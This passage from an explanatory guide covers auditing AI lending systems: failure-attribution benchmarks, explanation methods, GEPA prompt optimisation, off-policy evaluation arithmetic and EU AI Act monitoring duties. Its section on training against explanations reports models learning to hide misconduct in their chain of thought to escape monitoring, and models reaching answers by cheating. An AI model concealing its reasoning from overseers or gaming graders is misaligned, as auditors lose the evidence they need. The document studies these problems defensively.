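| TRAIL, research / software | GPT-5.4, each call separately | 62% / 64% | Madvil and colleagues |

The Who&When figures come from different subsets, so small differences between them mean little. Zheng and colleagues' percentages would fit a test on just 63 short logs and 28 long ones, in which case 39.3% would be 11 correct answers out of 28. DeFA also scored 80.3% on part of a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, but researchers planted the errors in that benchmark, and even the simplest method found about 70% of them.

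There is more reason to be cautious about the TRAIL scores. Madvil and colleagues work for Deepchecks and tested the company's own system. Their score is the share of reported errors that match a label, so missed errors don't lower it. They also found inconsistent labels. In one record, a model repeatedly sent a badly formed command to a tool, and the annotators blamed the tool in two steps and the model in the next two. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) also calls such labels costly and often ambiguous. A system can therefore lose points for disagreeing with a doubtful label.

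A wrong guess can still save an auditor time if it is close to the error. DeFA came within three steps of the labelled error in 71.7% of cases, although a window that wide covers most of a ten-step log. *FALAT* (2026) describes a similar method and reports that its wrong guesses on long logs were also usually close to the right step.

These tools are more useful for finding patterns. All three of Zhang and colleagues' methods identified the agent that caused the most failures in one system, despite many errors on single cases. A bank could use such a tool to decide which part of its system to examine first, but shouldn't use it to decide which employee or supplier was to blame for a particular refusal.

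The results also depend heavily on what the organisation recorded. Chen and colleagues tested their method on 220 failures with complete records, including the inputs each agent received and the system's configuration. It correctly identified the step that caused the failure in 30% of cases, but in only 17% when it had just the outputs. Letting it rerun the system from suspected steps raised the result from 30% to 33%. That gain is small, but a rerun also provides evidence that a log can't, as the title of *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) suggests.

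### Faults that nobody has noticed

All of these methods start with someone looking for errors in the records. But a model can depend on something irrelevant without producing an obvious failure. Suppose a model reads scanned loan applications, and the branch with the worst scanner also had the most defaults. The model might learn to refuse applicants whose forms are blurred.

Explanations may not reveal such faults, although researchers once hoped they would. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models to rely on signals planted in the data, such as a blurred background. They tested three kinds of explanation: lists of the features that mattered most, measures of how much a named concept mattered, and rankings of the most influential training examples. None was effective when the user didn't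 already know what to look for, especially if the signal was hard to see. Feature lists could also suggest that a model relied on a planted signal when it didn't.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) questioned how general that result was. It proposed a measure that works for every type of explanation and concluded that some types may detect unknown signals. It also noted that the field had no agreed way to compare explanations, so the disagreement is partly about what counts as detection. Neither result gives a bank good reason to treat a clean explanation as proof that its model has no hidden fault. If an auditor suspects the scanner, a more direct test is to blur a few clear forms and run them again.

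### A system that learns from its own traces

Developers can also let software read the records and propose the corrections. GEPA, which Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) introduced, rewrites the instructions of a language model system and leaves the model itself unchanged. It works in a loop:

1. GEPA runs the system on a few training tasks and saves the transcripts, the scores and any comments from the scoring program, such as an error message.
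2. A language model reads all this, works out what went wrong and writes new instructions for one part of the system.
3. GEPA runs the same tasks again. If the score improves, it tests the new instructions on a larger set of tasks and keeps them as a candidate.
4. It picks a candidate to improve next from those that achieved the best score on at least one task. This preserves instructions that are good at something unusual even if their average is low.

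One of the systems answered questions by searching twice. Its original instruction for the second search was a single line that named the inputs and the output. GEPA's version told the model to look for what the first search had missed and not to rephrase the question. It gave the example of a question about a region's population when the first search had found only a parish's population.

Agrawal and colleagues measured the results on test questions that GEPA hadn't used. With Qwen3 8B, a small open model, GEPA raised the average score over six sets of tasks by 9.6 points, from 45.2 to 54.9. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model's weights in response to scores, raised it by 3.7 points and needed 24,000 runs per set, compared with about 1,800 to 7,100 for GEPA. With GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA raised the average by 12.2 points. On Qwen3 8B, GEPA added 20 points on the two-search questions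 but less than 2 on a test of following instructions, and reinforcement learning did better on competition mathematics.

Diagnoses from DeFA have helped in a similar way. Deng and colleagues gave them to a program that writes reusable advice for agents working on spreadsheets. In four experiments, each with 100 new tasks, accuracy was 6 to 15 points higher than when the program used its own diagnoses. The smaller gains could be due to chance, but accuracy was higher in all four experiments.

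A diagnosis can be useful here even if it's wrong, because the developers keep a change only if scores improve. An auditor explaining why one applicant was refused can't rely on that safeguard. A bank using GEPA would also have to choose the score carefully. If the score rewarded recommendations that officers confirmed, and officers confirmed nearly everything, it would give GEPA little information about good lending.

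Small changes to instructions can also do unexpected harm. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse, looking for harmless-looking additions that would lower a model's score. Inserting a few facts about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on mathematics problems from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model began copying a placeholder from the instructions instead of giving its answer. A bank should therefore rerun all its regression tests whenever it edits its letter-writing instructions, even if the edit looks minor.

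### Estimating a new policy from old decisions

Before it changes a policy, the bank can sometimes use old records to estimate how the new one would have performed. The standard method is *inverse propensity scoring*:

estimated score = (1/*n*) × Σ *rᵢ* × (new policy's probability of the logged choice / old policy's probability of that choice).

Here *n* is the number of cases and *rᵢ* is the outcome of case *i*, such as 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one. The method gives more weight to choices that the new policy would make more often than the old one did.

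In an invented case, the bank sends 20% of 1,000 applications to a thorough human review, chosen at random, and lets the system decide the rest. Experienced colleagues later judge that 150 of the 200 reviewed applications were decided correctly. The bank wants to know what would happen if it reviewed every application. Under that policy the probability of review is 1, so each reviewed case has a weight of 1/0.2 = 5. The other 800 have a weight of 0, because the new policy would never leave them unreviewed. The estimate is

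(150 × 5) / 1,000 = 0.75.

Each case contributes either 5 or 0 to the average, and 15% of them contribute 5. The standard error is therefore

√((5² × 0.15 − 0.75²) / 1,000) ≈ 0.06.

If 560 of the other 800 decisions were correct, the same method gives "review none" a score of 0.70. The difference of 0.05 is too small to show that reviewing everything would help.

Suppose the bank had reviewed only 10 applications (1%) and 8 of those decisions were correct. The weight would be 100, the estimate 0.80, and the standard error about 0.28. One more correct decision would raise the estimate by 0.10. The usual 95% interval would run from about 0.25 to 1.35, although no score can exceed 1. According to *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2011), the method's main weakness is that its results vary widely when the old and new policies differ a lot. *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human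 Feedback* (2024) reports the same problem when people's ratings of a language model's answers are used to estimate how another model would do.

When every case has the same chance of review, the bank could divide 150 by 200, which gives the same estimate with a smaller standard error of about 0.03. The weights are needed when the chances differ. Suppose the bank reviews half of its 200 applications for large loans and 60 of those 100 decisions are right. It also reviews a tenth of its 800 applications for small loans, and 72 of those 80 decisions are right. Dividing 132 by 180 gives 0.73. The weighted estimate is (60 × 2 + 72 × 10) / 1,000 = 0.84, which is higher because most applications are for small loans, where more of the decisions are right.

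### When old decisions can't answer the question

The bank can't calculate these weights if it never recorded the probabilities. It could estimate the probabilities from the records, and a *doubly robust* method combines that estimate with a second model that predicts the outcomes. *Doubly-Robust Off-Policy Evaluation with Estimated Logging Policy* (2024) proves that its version approaches the right answer as the data grow if either model is correctly specified. But if officers picked cases for review because something about them seemed odd, and didn't record why, the model of their choices would be wrong. The model of outcomes could be wrong too, since the oddity might also affect whether the decision was correct.

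The bank's records since 24 August cannot show whether lowering its cut-off from 560 to 540 would produce more good loans. It has refused everyone below 560 in that time, so their old probability of acceptance is zero and calculating the weight would mean dividing by zero. *Effective Evaluation using Logged Bandit Feedback from Multiple Loggers* (2017) calls the missing condition *support*, meaning that the old policy must sometimes have made the choices the new one would make. No formula can make up for its absence, because the bank never learned whether those people would have repaid. Colleagues can reassess the applications, but that would measure their opinions rather than repayment.

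The bank has some evidence from before 24 August, when it still accepted people who scored between 540 and 559. However, it raised the cut-off because defaults were rising, so earlier borrowers may not resemble later ones. It could also accept a random 5% of applicants in that range and record the probability. Each of those loans would have a weight of 20, and the bank would wait years to learn its outcome. The bank would have to justify using a lottery to decide which applicants get a loan.

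### When training on explanations spoils the evidence

Developers can use the written reasons in a record to find faults or to train the model to write better reasons, but these two uses conflict. Suppose an auditor finds that the bank's language model often mentions postcodes in its chain of thought before refusing applicants, and the developers then train the model with a penalty for every mention. The model can avoid the penalty by ignoring postcodes, or by continuing to use them without saying so. Either way, the mentions disappear, and the auditor loses the clue that led them to the problem.

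Experiments show that penalising a model for revealing misconduct in its chain of thought can teach it to hide the misconduct rather than stop it. The same pressure can arise without such training, for example if developers build ten versions of a model and keep the one whose explanations attract the fewest complaints.

As of 2026, OpenAI says it hides the chain of thought from its automated graders. A grader given only the answer and the actions can't reward a model for making its reasoning look harmless. This removes the direct pressure on the reasoning but doesn't guarantee that it will be informative, since OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Another drawback is that a grader without access to the reasoning may reward a right answer that the model reached by cheating.

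The problem extends beyond chains of thought, because developers can adapt a system to any test they have seen. An auditor can guard against this by withholding some evidence from developers. In the postcode case, the auditor would keep a private set of applications, replay each with only the postcode changed, and count how often the recommendation changes. If the system no longer mentions the postcode but its recommendations still change, the training has hidden the fault without correcting it.

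A bank can't correct the faults found in a held-out audit unless the auditor reports them. The auditor can keep the test cases private while reporting, for example, that postcodes still affect refusals, and can replace any case the developers see. If the private set contains real applicants who were wrongly refused, the auditor should tell the bank who they are at once, even though those cases can then no longer be used as tests.

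### Monitoring and incident reports under the AI Act

In the European Union, Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how a system performs throughout its lifetime, following a written plan, and to use the data to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. This is called *post-market monitoring*. Deployers may supply the data. In the loan case, the software company must do the monitoring but relies on the bank for most of the evidence. The company won't learn about the repaid car loan, or about any borrower who defaults, unless the bank tells it.

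Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they happened. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. One refusal based on an outdated debt probably wouldn't qualify, but a scoring model that unlawfully discriminated against an ethnic group could. The provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and generally within 15 days of learning about the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider can send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

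Like the right to an explanation, both articles are in Chapter IX of the Act, so it is also unclear whether they bind providers of credit-scoring systems before December 2027.

After reporting an incident, the provider must investigate it and take corrective action. Under Article 73, it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. A company that found discrimination in scoring model 4.2 would need to report it before experimenting on the only copy. Keeping an exact copy of each version lets the company correct the live system while investigators examine the version that made the decisions.
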